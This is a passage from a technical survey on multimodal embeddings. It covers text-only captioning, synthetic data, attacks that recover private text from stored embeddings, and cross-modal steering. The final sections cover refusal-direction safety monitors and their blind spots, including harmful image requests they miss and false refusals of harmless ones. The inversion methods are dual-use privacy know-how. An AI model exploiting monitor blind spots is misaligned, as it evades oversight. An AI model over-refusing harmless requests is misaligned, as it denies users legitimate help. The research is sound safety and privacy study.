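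Projection replaces the photograph's vector with a weighted average of caption vectors, giving the most weight to the captions most similar to the photograph. With a temperature of 0.1, the dog caption in the example gets a weight of 0.998 and the cat caption gets 0.002. The average is almost exactly the dog caption's vector, so the decoder receives the kind of input it was trained on. But the average can't represent anything that none of the captions mention.

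In retrieval, the program looks up captions similar to the photograph and gives them to the decoder as text. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, combined this with noise and a shift in a captioner called TOMCap. Their shift also matches the spread of the two sets of vectors. Each component $t$ of a text embedding becomes

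$$t'=(t-\mu_T)\,\frac{\sigma_I}{\sigma_T}+\mu_I,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that component for texts ($T$) or images ($I$). Estimating these numbers doesn't require knowing which caption belongs to which image.

The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO photographs. CIDEr compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same photograph and weights less common phrases more heavily. Scores can exceed 100.

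| Captioner | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| CapDec (2022), noise | 91.8 |
| TOMCap (2025), no shift | 79.3 |
| TOMCap, means matched | 102.2 |
| TOMCap, means and spread matched | 103.4 |
| TOMCap, as above with a larger decoder | 108.3 |
| ClipCap, trained on captioned photographs | 113.1 |

TOMCap comes close to ClipCap, but its improvement over CapDec comes partly from a newer image encoder and from captions retrieved from a collection of about 16 million, not only from a better treatment of the gap. It scored 101.6 with retrieved captions but no embedding, and 76.6 with the embedding but no retrieved captions. The second score is lower than CapDec's, although CapDec had a larger decoder. Most of the information therefore reached the decoder as ordinary text. Fonseca and colleagues think the shift helped mainly by making the retrieved captions more suitable. After the shift, adding noise to the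 decoder's input raised the score by at most 1.5 points.

A captioner also scores higher on COCO if it imitates the style of COCO captions. When Nukrai and colleagues trained CapDec on captions from another collection, Flickr30k, its COCO score fell to 27.3. TOMCap's large caption collection seems to help it describe unfamiliar subjects. TOMCap scored 75.7 on photographs of objects outside COCO's categories, compared with 28.7 for CapDec.

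Training on text makes a captioner's style easier to change. Nukrai and colleagues trained versions that write romantic or humorous captions without collecting a photograph for each example. They also suggest reducing bias by editing the training captions. For instance, replacing "man" with "woman" in some captions about snowboarding is much easier than finding more photographs of women snowboarding.

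### From text to pictures

The same swap works in the other direction. A developer trains a generator to rebuild pictures from their image embeddings, then gives it the embedding of a sentence. The modality gap causes the same difficulty. Nukrai and colleagues note that a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues had already used noise in training an image generator without captions.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from 2022, adds a network called a prior between the two encoders' spaces. The prior learns from captioned pictures to produce a plausible image embedding for a given text. A diffusion model then turns that embedding into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps. Many image embeddings can fit the same text. For example, "a dog on a beach" leaves open the breed, the weather and the dog's position. Running the prior again can therefore give a different embedding and a different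 picture.

OpenAI reported that DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube and often mixed up the colours. OpenAI suggested that CLIP's embeddings don't clearly record which colour belongs to which object.

Stable Diffusion's generator instead receives a series of vectors from CLIP's text encoder, one for each token position, and learns from captioned pictures how to use them. It therefore never has to switch from image vectors to text vectors. A series of vectors can also keep more of a sentence than one vector. In their experiment with SDXL, Murphy and Brostow changed vectors of this kind to turn a wardrobe into a fish.

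### Generated pictures as training data

A captioner can also learn from captions paired with pictures generated from them, so its input is image vectors both in training and in use. In *Improving Cross-modal Alignment with Synthetic Pairs for Text-only Image Captioning*, Liu, Liu and Ma (2023) found that training directly on such pairs gave limited results, because pictures generated from short captions have less detail than real photographs.

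The SynTIC method adjusts the CLIP vector of each generated picture until the vector is more similar to the picture's own caption than to other captions. It then projects the vector onto caption vectors, as described above, and adds the names of objects that a detector finds in the picture. Real photographs go through the same projection when the captioner is in use.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioning with Multi-Context Synthetic Data*, improved the generated pictures instead. A picture generated from a caption such as "a man on a bicycle" tends to show little else, while a real street contains much more. They grouped similar captions and had GPT-3.5 choose those that could describe the same scene and combine them into one sentence. They then generated a picture from that sentence with Stable Diffusion and used it as a training example for all the chosen captions.

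On COCO, SynTIC scored 101.1 and the method by Ma and colleagues scored 96.6, both above CapDec's 91.8. On Flickr30k, SynTIC scored 56.6, compared with 39.1 for CapDec, and equaled BUTD, an older captioner trained on real pairs. But DeCap, which learns from text and uses projection without generated pictures, scored 56.7. The benefit of generated pictures therefore depends on the test and on which method they are compared with. The newer TOMCap, which generates no pictures, beat both picture-based methods on COCO, although its larger encoder and caption collection make the comparison unequal.

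SynTIC's adjustment can correct only differences that CLIP represents, because it moves a picture's vector toward its caption within CLIP's space. If a generated picture shows four dogs instead of the three in its caption, and CLIP's vectors hardly reflect the number, the adjusted vector will match the caption well and the mistake will remain in the training data.

### Synthetic tables

Language models can generate tables by writing each row as text, such as "protein: 6.2, fat: 3.4" for a table of foods. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in many such rows, then has it write new rows and converts them into a table. Shuffling the order of the fields during training teaches the model to predict any field from any others.

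In principle, this can reproduce every relationship in the table, because the probability of a whole row is a product of the probabilities of its fields:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

Each factor after the first depends on the fields already written. If the model makes little use of those fields, it writes each new one almost independently of the rest of the row. The values in each column can then be right even though the relationships between columns are lost.

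In the following example, the generated table contains exactly the same areas and rents as the real one, paired differently.

| Area (m²) | Real rent | Generated rent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 900 |
| 50 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 70 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 90 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

The real and generated tables have identical averages, ranges and standard deviations, and a 70-square-metre flat renting for 600 isn't absurd by itself. But the correlation between area and rent is 1 in the real table and 0 in the generated one. A straight line fitted to the real table adds 15 to the rent for each square metre. A line fitted to the generated table predicts a rent of 1,050 for every flat, which is off by an average of 300 for the real flats.

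A generator can pass a check on every pair of columns and still completely lose a rule that involves three. Suppose a table has three yes/no columns, and the third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. If all four combinations of the first two are equally common, no two columns are related to each other, yet any two together determine the third.

*MOMATUNE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models use such relationships. The researchers hid one value in a record, asked the model to fill it in, and scored it mainly by how many answers fell within 10% of the true value. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with no special training on the tables, scored 0.106 on average over eight datasets. Always answering with the field's median, which ignores the rest of the record, would have scored 0.212.

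Training on complete records raised the score to 0.401. The researchers also replaced the rest of a record with values from a different record. In three datasets, the untrained model scored only 0.058 higher with the correct record than with the mismatched one. After training, the difference was 0.167, so the model had learned to use relationships between fields. The experiment tested only single missing values, so it doesn't show how realistic a complete generated table would be, but a model that can't predict one field from the others is unlikely to get their relationships right.

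The usual training loss also doesn't reliably reflect the size of a numerical error. In 0.4271, raising the first decimal digit by one changes the number a thousand times as much as raising the fourth. If each digit is a token, the loss counts either change as one wrong token. Lyu and colleagues found that raising the first digit moved the untrained model's embedding of a record only about twice as far as raising the fourth. After training on records with the fields in varying order, the ratio was almost 18.

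### Judging realism

To compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, researchers often embed both and compute the Fréchet distance:

$$d^2=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the mean vectors of the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the components vary together. $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single component, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator that produces the same convincing picture of a dog every time gets a poor score because its pictures vary too little.

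This distance compares whole collections and doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt. To measure that, researchers often use the cosine between the picture's CLIP vector and the prompt's. If pictures of three dogs and four dogs both have a cosine of 0.30 with "three dogs", the cosine doesn't show which one fits the prompt. A generator that relies on the same CLIP vectors is likely to draw the wrong number of dogs, and the cosine is unlikely to reveal the error.

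Tables have the same problem. If a language model's embeddings behave like those of the untrained model that Lyu and colleagues tested, judging generated rows by them would hardly distinguish a serious error in the first decimal place from a negligible one in the fourth. A separate object counter for pictures, or simple arithmetic for tables, is more likely to catch these errors because it doesn't depend on the generator's vectors.

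One way to test whether generated data is useful is to train a predictor on it and then try the predictor on real data withheld from the generator. The rent table would fail this test. The test covers only the chosen task, though, and a table that is useful for predicting rent can still misrepresent everything else.

A generator can also achieve high realism by copying, since reproducing its training pictures would give it an excellent Fréchet distance. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion from the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in its training data, and found about 100 near-copies. That is a small share, but it means generated data can contain private or copyrighted material. Developers can look for copies by comparing each generated item with its nearest neighbours in the training data, but a check based on embeddings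 may miss copied details that the embeddings don't represent.

A realistic picture doesn't necessarily show something real, either. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people tried to distinguish photographs of faces from generated ones and were right 48.2% of the time, close to chance. The generator didn't use text embeddings, so convincing fakes don't require a shared space. A shared space adds control by letting a person describe the desired picture in words.

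### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Many organisations store documents as embeddings so that people can search them by meaning. The vectors are unreadable, and some organisations treat them as less sensitive than the text. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 why this is risky. Their method, vec2text, guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stored vector and revises the guess. In its best reported setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

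In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on embeddings from two commercial services and an older open model. All the texts had 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share of texts that the method recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | OpenAI (%) | Mistral (%) | GTR-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
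| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were prompts from a public collection, not patient records. Many such prompts have similar wording, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease, so the decoder may have produced part of the text from common phrasing alone. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often the decoder would succeed with a mismatched vector, so they can't tell how much of the text came from the embedding. They also trained each attack only once, and the differences between services could reflect how well the method suits each one.

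Inexact reconstructions were usually close to the original. All three models averaged above 87 out of 100 for similarity of meaning on every kind of ordinary prose. A high average can still include reconstructions with a wrong name or dose, which may be the most sensitive detail, and the study didn't measure how often the method recovered those details.

Face embeddings carry a similar risk. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks reconstructed faces from the embeddings that recognition systems store. Even when developers had trained the systems to reveal less, attackers could re-identify at least 30% of users in systems that were at least 80% accurate.

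### Translating between models without matching pairs

vec2text has to embed its own guesses with the model that produced the stored vectors. An intruder who doesn't know which model that was, or can't use it, would seem to have no way to begin. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that this protection is weaker than it appears. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of a known model without a single text embedded by both.

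The method trains networks to translate in both directions, with several requirements. Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from the known model's real vectors, and translating a vector there and back should return roughly the original:

$$F_2(F_1(x))\approx x.$$

These two requirements alone would allow serious mistakes. A translator could swap the positions of texts about dogs and texts about tax returns, then reverse the swap when translating back. The method therefore also requires translations to preserve the similarities between vectors. If texts about dogs are close to texts about cats, their translations should be too, which rules out the swap. In one test, removing this requirement lowered accuracy from 91% to zero.

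Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets made from different texts, and tested it on new texts. For five text embedding models, the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. Three of the models share the same underlying architecture, and their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. For the other combinations, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but after translation the correct vector was still the closest in 82% to 100% of cases.

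Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar text. Translators between models with different architectures had learned from text based on Wikipedia, and on medical records they put the correct vector first in only 1% to 60% of cases. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP's text vectors ranged from 0% to 72%. Accuracy also depended on the number of stored vectors from the unknown model. In one test, it was 92% with a million vectors and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

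### What the translated vectors revealed

A translated vector can reveal what a document is about even if nobody can recover its words. Jha and colleagues compared translated vectors from medical records with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions and picked the ten closest descriptions for each record. When they translated between models with different architectures, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of the records. The figure was 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors, and 76% to 100% when the same model embedded both the records and the descriptions.

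The researchers also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from Enron, whose internal messages became public after the company collapsed. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. For the most favourable pair of models, 80% did, compared with 67% for tweets. The reconstructions were far from exact. A message saying that an expense report was ready for approval became garbled text about an expense statement, with an invented date. An intruder could learn the subject of such a message, but could also wrongly believe that the invented details came from the sender.

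### A linear translator

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the neural translator with one that is close to a rotation. The method finds groups of similar texts in each space and matches the groups by how they relate to one another, as one might match two unlabelled maps by the distances between cities. It then estimates a rotation from these matches and improves it.

On the same kind of text and the same five models, Dar's method ranked the correct vector first in 96% to 100% of cases. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and it needed about 26,000 vectors from each model instead of a million. It was also more stable, although one pair of models needed different settings and occasionally dropped to about 90%. Vec2vec's long running time and need for a large database therefore can't be relied on as protection.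 Dar's results come from texts drawn from one source for both models, so they don't show how well the method would work on medical records.

Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which text models converge on a universal structure that translation can recover. The rotation's success fits this idea, but a rotation can find the right vector even if the models' geometries aren't identical. In Dar's tests, the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71 after subtracting each model's mean. This was enough to identify the correct vector because the other candidates were usually even less similar.

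Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared the distances between texts in Mistral's and OpenAI's embeddings. The correlation was above 0.8 for texts that are close together but nearly zero for texts far apart. The researchers used the short distances to link vectors of the same text in two databases. Starting from only 15 known pairs, they found over 90% of the matches in one collection. Text embedding models thus seem to share local neighbourhoods much more reliably than the overall arrangement of texts.

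The successes without known pairs all concern text. A rotation can work well between images and text when researchers have pairs to fit it on. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), one rotation with a change of scale retrieved the matching X-ray or report in 77% to 80% of cases, while a rotation fitted on mismatched pairs did no better than chance. This doesn't show that someone could translate a collection of unknown image vectors into text without any pairs.

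### Protecting stored vectors

Simple changes to stored vectors may offer little protection. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes the number. A secret rotation preserves all distances, so searches would still work, but vec2vec and its successor look for this kind of hidden relation between two spaces.

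Adding noise to the vectors can remove information, but it also makes searches less accurate. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) therefore compares several kinds of noise by how much they hide and how useful the vectors remain. CapDec's decoder learned to write good captions from noisy vectors because its training included noise, and an attacker could train a decoder in the same way. A defence tested only against decoders trained on clean vectors may therefore look safer than it is.

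Elaasar and Lopes recommend that organisations control access to embeddings, and limit how long they keep them, according to how sensitive the original text is. An organisation that deletes a document but keeps its embedding may still hold some of the document's content.

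## Steering and refusal carried from text to images

Developers can use steering to control a model as well as to study it, because adding a vector while the model runs takes much less computation than retraining it. They need examples to find the vector, and examples that differ in only one respect are easier to write as sentences than to collect as pictures. If a vector found in text also worked on images, developers could adjust how a model handles pictures without collecting example pictures.

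### From examples to a direction

The most common method starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Researchers record the activations for both inputs at a chosen layer, subtract one from the other and average the differences over many pairs. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, scale the result to length 1 before adding it:

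$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the happy and sad versions of pair $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model toward sadness.

Suppose the happy sentences have an average activation of (5, 4) and the sad ones (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that pictures lie in a different region, where sad faces average (−7, 2) and happy faces average (−4, 6). Adding the text direction at a strength of 5 moves the average sad face by (3, 4), exactly to the average happy face.

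This works even though the vectors for the average happy sentence and the average happy face are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.09. Subtracting one version from the other removes whatever they have in common, such as being a sentence or being a photograph. A steering vector can therefore carry over despite a modality gap, provided that the differences within each format point in similar directions.

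### Text vectors that help a model read pictures

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors from three text-only language models and added them to vision-language models built on those language models.

In a simple demonstration, the researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the image positions at layer 20. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only model. As the strength increased, "orange" became the most likely answer, and its probability peaked at a strength of 50. Above 75, the most likely answer was "red".

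To improve the models' answers, the researchers then made a vector for spatial relations by averaging the activations of words that express them and subtracting the average for other words in the same sentences. They made a vector for counting in the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, depending on where they added these vectors. The last column shows accuracy with a written instruction instead, chosen from 30 because it worked best on a separate training set.

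| Model | Questions | No steering | Image positions | Text positions | Both | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Relations | 76.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Relations | 79.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | Relations | 73.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
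| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

The improvement on spatial relations came mostly from steering at the text positions. This result shows that a vector from the text-only model still works after a developer adds image input, but it is weaker evidence that the vector works on image activations. Steering at the question's words might make the model give more weight to layout without changing how it represents the picture.

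The gains on counting are small. The scores are all multiples of 1/150, so each test probably had 150 questions, and a gain of 2.7 points would be four more correct answers. Vectors from sparse autoencoders raised the score slightly more in one case, by 3.3 points. Other vectors made from linear probes lowered some scores by up to 2 points. The counting vector represents quantity in general, so these results can't show whether the difference between "four" and "three" carries over to a photograph.

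### Emotion vectors at image positions

The emotion experiments by Xing and colleagues test transfer to images more directly, because the researchers added their emotion vectors only at the image positions. They made the vectors from stories or from photographs of faces, and added them at a strength of half the average length of an activation. They then asked the model how the person felt and measured the change in the log-probability of the added emotion.

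The table shows the results for one collection of face photographs. The random vectors had the same length as the emotion vectors.

| Model | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.77 | +4.96 | +0.19 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +1.88 | +2.19 | +0.11 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +1.20 | +1.29 | +0.02 |

A rise of 4.77 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 118. In Qwen3-VL, the text vectors also lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by 1.09 on average, and subtracting the vectors reversed both effects. The average cosine between Qwen3-VL's text and image vectors was only 0.25. The researchers tested photographs that the models had classified correctly in a separate run, so the vectors pushed the models away from a correct answer.

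In further tests of Qwen3-VL, steering at this strength changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of the photographs, but its answer about gender for only 2%. However, adding anger or fear also made the model more likely to call a person dangerous, and adding happiness made it more likely to call the person safe. A developer who corrects one property may therefore change a related one by accident.

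Making an emotion more probable doesn't always change the model's answer. Adding disgust made "disgusted" the answer for fewer than 1% of 3,500 photographs, while adding other emotions produced the matching answer for 14% to 60%.

### Between writing and drawing

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the same steering vector works for both writing text and generating images in UniAR, Liquid and Emu3.5, three models that use the same weights for both tasks. They made vectors for eight properties from 100 pairs of sentences and from 100 pairs of pictures. To make each picture pair, they generated a scene and had an image editor change it in opposite directions, for example by making a kitchen spotless in one picture and filthy in the other.

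The researchers added each vector while the model generated text or an image. They then used another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to judge whether the steered or unsteered output showed more of the property. They presented the two outputs in random order, and Gemini's judgments agreed reasonably well with those of human judges.

The researchers measured transfer by plotting the success rate, as scored by the judge, against steering strength and taking the area under the curve. Recovery is this area divided by the area for a vector from the format being steered. For example, if a text vector has an area of 0.60 when steering images and an image vector has 0.75, the recovery is 0.80. A recovery of 1 means the vector from the other format works equally well. The table gives the recovery in UniAR's middle layers, along with the cosine between the text and image vectors.

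| Property | Text vector on images | Image vector on text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Old or young | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Dirty or clean | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Large or small | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Near or far | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Red or blue | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Right or left | 0.07 | – | −0.02 |

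The average recovery was 0.84 for images and 0.74 for text. The vector for left and right hardly worked, and one value is missing because even the text vector had little effect on text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20, probably because the image vectors were weak in these models, with only about half the area they had in UniAR. In both models, image vectors steered text less reliably and came close to the text vectors only in late layers.

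Earlier in 2026, Yu Wang and Sharon Li reported that vectors made for image generation transferred poorly to text. Zeng and colleagues point out that this work mainly used a model with separate weights for the two tasks, and made both kinds of vector from text inputs. It also tested short answers to fixed questions rather than free writing. The two results may therefore differ because the models and methods differed.

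### Strength and damage

Even when recovery is 1, the two vectors may need different strengths to work equally well. Zeng and colleagues tested each kind of vector over its own range of strengths, which they extended until the outputs began to break down. To steer images in UniAR, they used strengths up to 10 for image vectors and up to 15 for text vectors. The limits were 1.5 and 5 in Emu3.5, and 0.5 and 1.5 in Liquid. A developer who used a text vector to steer images in Liquid without changing the strength could therefore see much less effect than they would expect from the recovery.

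Steering text generation required still larger strengths, up to 100 in UniAR and 25 in the other two. In Emu3.5, this may be partly because text activations are about 19 times as long as image activations, so the same vector makes a smaller relative change. That can't be the main reason in UniAR, where text and image activations have nearly the same length.

Steering had its greatest effect on text at about 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency had already fallen to about three-quarters of its normal level. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent. Images tolerated stronger steering. At 60% of the maximum strength, steering had more than 90% of its greatest effect on images, and they kept about 90% of their normal visual quality.

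A vector can also bring in associations that were absent from the examples used to make it. Zeng and colleagues made one from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". When they added it during image generation, suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry appeared. A vector made from English and French sentences produced mansard roofs and ornate shop fronts, but it also made the people in the images look more feminine. The examples differed only in language, so a reader would have had little reason to expect this change in the people.

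Transfer from pictures to text could be just as indirect. A vector for low image resolution made descriptions shorter and vaguer, and the model sometimes wrote that it wasn't sure what it was doing. One reply fell to 36 words from a usual 65, while replies with random vectors of the same size ran from 57 to 73 words.

### How a low cosine can go with a similar effect

Two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect on an answer, because the effect depends on how the model's later layers respond to them. As with the Jacobian lens, adding a small vector $v$ raises an answer's score by about $u\cdot v$, where $u$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Suppose $u$ is (1, 0, 0), the text vector for happiness is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1 and raise the score by 0.5, but their cosine is 0.25. They differ in the second and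 third components, which might reflect the style of the stories and the look of the photographs and don't affect this answer.

Xing and colleagues found some evidence that emotion vectors work this way. They rotated text and image vectors from three models into common coordinates, then combined them to find a small set of directions that distinguish the six emotions. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into the part that lies along these shared directions and the rest. The shared part raised the target emotion slightly more than the whole vector did, while the rest had very little effect. Qwen3-VL's own vectors helped define the shared directions, so the test isn't fully independent.

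A cosine of 0.25 is also far above chance, because cosines between random directions in Qwen3-VL's 4,096-dimensional space have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

The near–far vectors in UniAR transferred well with a cosine of only 0.03, so they need a different explanation. If the later layers respond equally to two directions, so that $u$ is (0.71, 0.71), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise the score by 0.71 even though they are at right angles. The text and image vectors might therefore have the same effect while pointing in different directions. Noise can also lower the cosine. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors for emotion and for left and right varied noticeably depending on which half of the examples the researchers used.

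The cosine therefore does not reliably predict whether a vector will transfer. Across the three models, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.38. In UniAR, the correlation was 0.76 for text vectors applied to images but 0.17 for image vectors applied to text. In the other two models, the correlation for text vectors applied to images was slightly negative. A developer has to test the vector on the new format to find out whether it works.

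### Refusal as a monitor and a correction

A vision-language model often gets most of its safety training through its language model. Developers have many examples of dangerous text requests to train on, but far fewer that use images or video. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a language model refuses a request. If the same direction also controls refusal when a request includes images, safety training on text could carry over to those requests.

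D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found the direction using only text. They took the activation at the last position of each request, just before the model begins its answer. If $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average for malicious requests the model refused and $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ the average for ordinary requests it answered, the refusal direction is

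$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{acc}}}{\|\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{acc}}\|}.$$

The projection $h\cdot\hat d$ measures how far an activation lies along this direction. A monitor can calculate it for each request, whatever its format, and raise an alarm when the value passes a threshold. This takes one multiplication and one addition per component, so it adds almost no compute compared with running the model.

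The same number can serve as a correction. D'Incà and colleagues first tried the rule

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,$$

which makes a positive projection larger and a negative one more negative. With $\alpha=1$, both double. They asked three models to describe harmful and harmless images. In most layers, the models refused more of the harmful images, so the text direction does separate the two kinds of image to some extent.

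The correction also caused many false refusals. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless images. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, strengthening the correction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless images and lowered scores on a general test of image understanding. Gemma 3 had fewer false refusals at its best layer, but its safety was already getting worse at a strength of 2.

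### Why harmless images look like refused requests

An image input can shift an activation along the refusal direction whether or not the image is harmful. Suppose the average activation is (−2, 0) for text requests the model answers and (2, 0) for those it refuses. The refusal direction is then (1, 0), and a threshold of 0 separates the two groups. Suppose also that a harmless image has the activation (3, 6) and a harmful one has (5, 6). The harmful image has the larger projection, but both are above the threshold, so the correction pushes both toward refusal.

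D'Incà and colleagues estimated the part that comes from the format by giving the model randomly coloured images, which contain nothing safe or dangerous, and averaging the resulting activations. If this average is (4, 6), subtracting it changes the harmless image's activation to (−1, 0) and the harmful one's to (1, 0). A threshold of 0 now separates them. In all three models, this step made the refusal direction better at separating real harmful and harmless images.

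The full method, called MARS, adds two rules. If $h_c$ is the activation after the subtraction, the model gets a push only when $h_c\cdot\hat d$ is above zero. The size of the push is the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of the two text averages:

$$h'=h+r\,\hat d,\qquad r=\min\left(\|h_c-\mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\ \|h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|\right).$$

In the example, the harmless image gets no push. The harmful image is 3 away from the average for answered requests and 1 away from the average for refused ones, so it moves by 1, to that second average. The limit is meant to keep the activation within the region the model normally uses. The researchers choose the layer using text examples and the average for coloured images, so they don't need any dangerous pictures.

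The threshold matters a lot here because doubtful cases don't get a smaller push. An image at (0.1, 0) after the subtraction would move by 1.9, nearly twice as far as the clearly harmful one, and end up in the same place. If the coloured images give a slightly wrong estimate for a certain kind of photograph, a harmless photograph of that kind could get the full push.

D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on five models with text, images and video. On video attacks, they report a 59.4% gain in refusals for Qwen3-VL, which is large for a method that uses no dangerous videos. They also report that the models kept their performance on ordinary tasks. This doesn't show whether the models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, because such requests may be rare in those tasks. The researchers also count refusals by looking for standard phrases such as "I am sorry", which shows that a model declined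 but not whether it recognized the danger.

Most requests are harmless, so even a small rise in the false refusal rate can block many of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests with images are dangerous, and a correction raises the share of these that the model refuses from 50% to 90%. The model then refuses 40 more dangerous requests. If the false refusal rate also rises from 1% to 3%, the model refuses about 2,000 more harmless requests, or 50 for each additional dangerous one.

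### Danger that neither the text nor the image shows alone

Some requests are dangerous only because of the image that comes with them. "Can I take three of these?" is harmless with a photo of biscuits but risky with a photo of sleeping pills. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the loss of safety in such cases cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the danger, but to only 53.3% when the danger was in the image.

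The researchers examined 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to miss the dangerous part of the picture. For example, when asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, it gave tips on speaking clearly and never mentioned the gun in the photograph. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous part but didn't treat it as a reason for caution.

They then compared requests that had the same picture and the same underlying intent but were worded either harmlessly or in an openly harmful way. The activations for the two versions were similar in meaning but far apart along the refusal direction. A monitor that relies on that direction will therefore miss a harmful request if the model hasn't connected the picture with the danger, because the projection stays low. MARS would probably not steer the model in such a case either, since it can only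 strengthen a signal that is already there.

Attention offers a partial explanation. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while image patches with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention to the image. These shares aren't directly comparable, because a short question has far fewer tokens than an image. If the model spread its attention evenly over a ten-token question, each token would get 10%.

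Xiao and colleagues found that adding a vector derived from harmful text can still make a model more inclined to refuse dangerous requests it had missed. They calculated the vector by subtracting the model's average activation for the missed requests from its average for openly harmful text, then added it to the activations for those requests. At most layers, the vector had the same effect on ordinary questions about pictures. The effects differed most just before the layers tied to refusal, at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, where the vector affected the dangerous requests much more than the ordinary questions.

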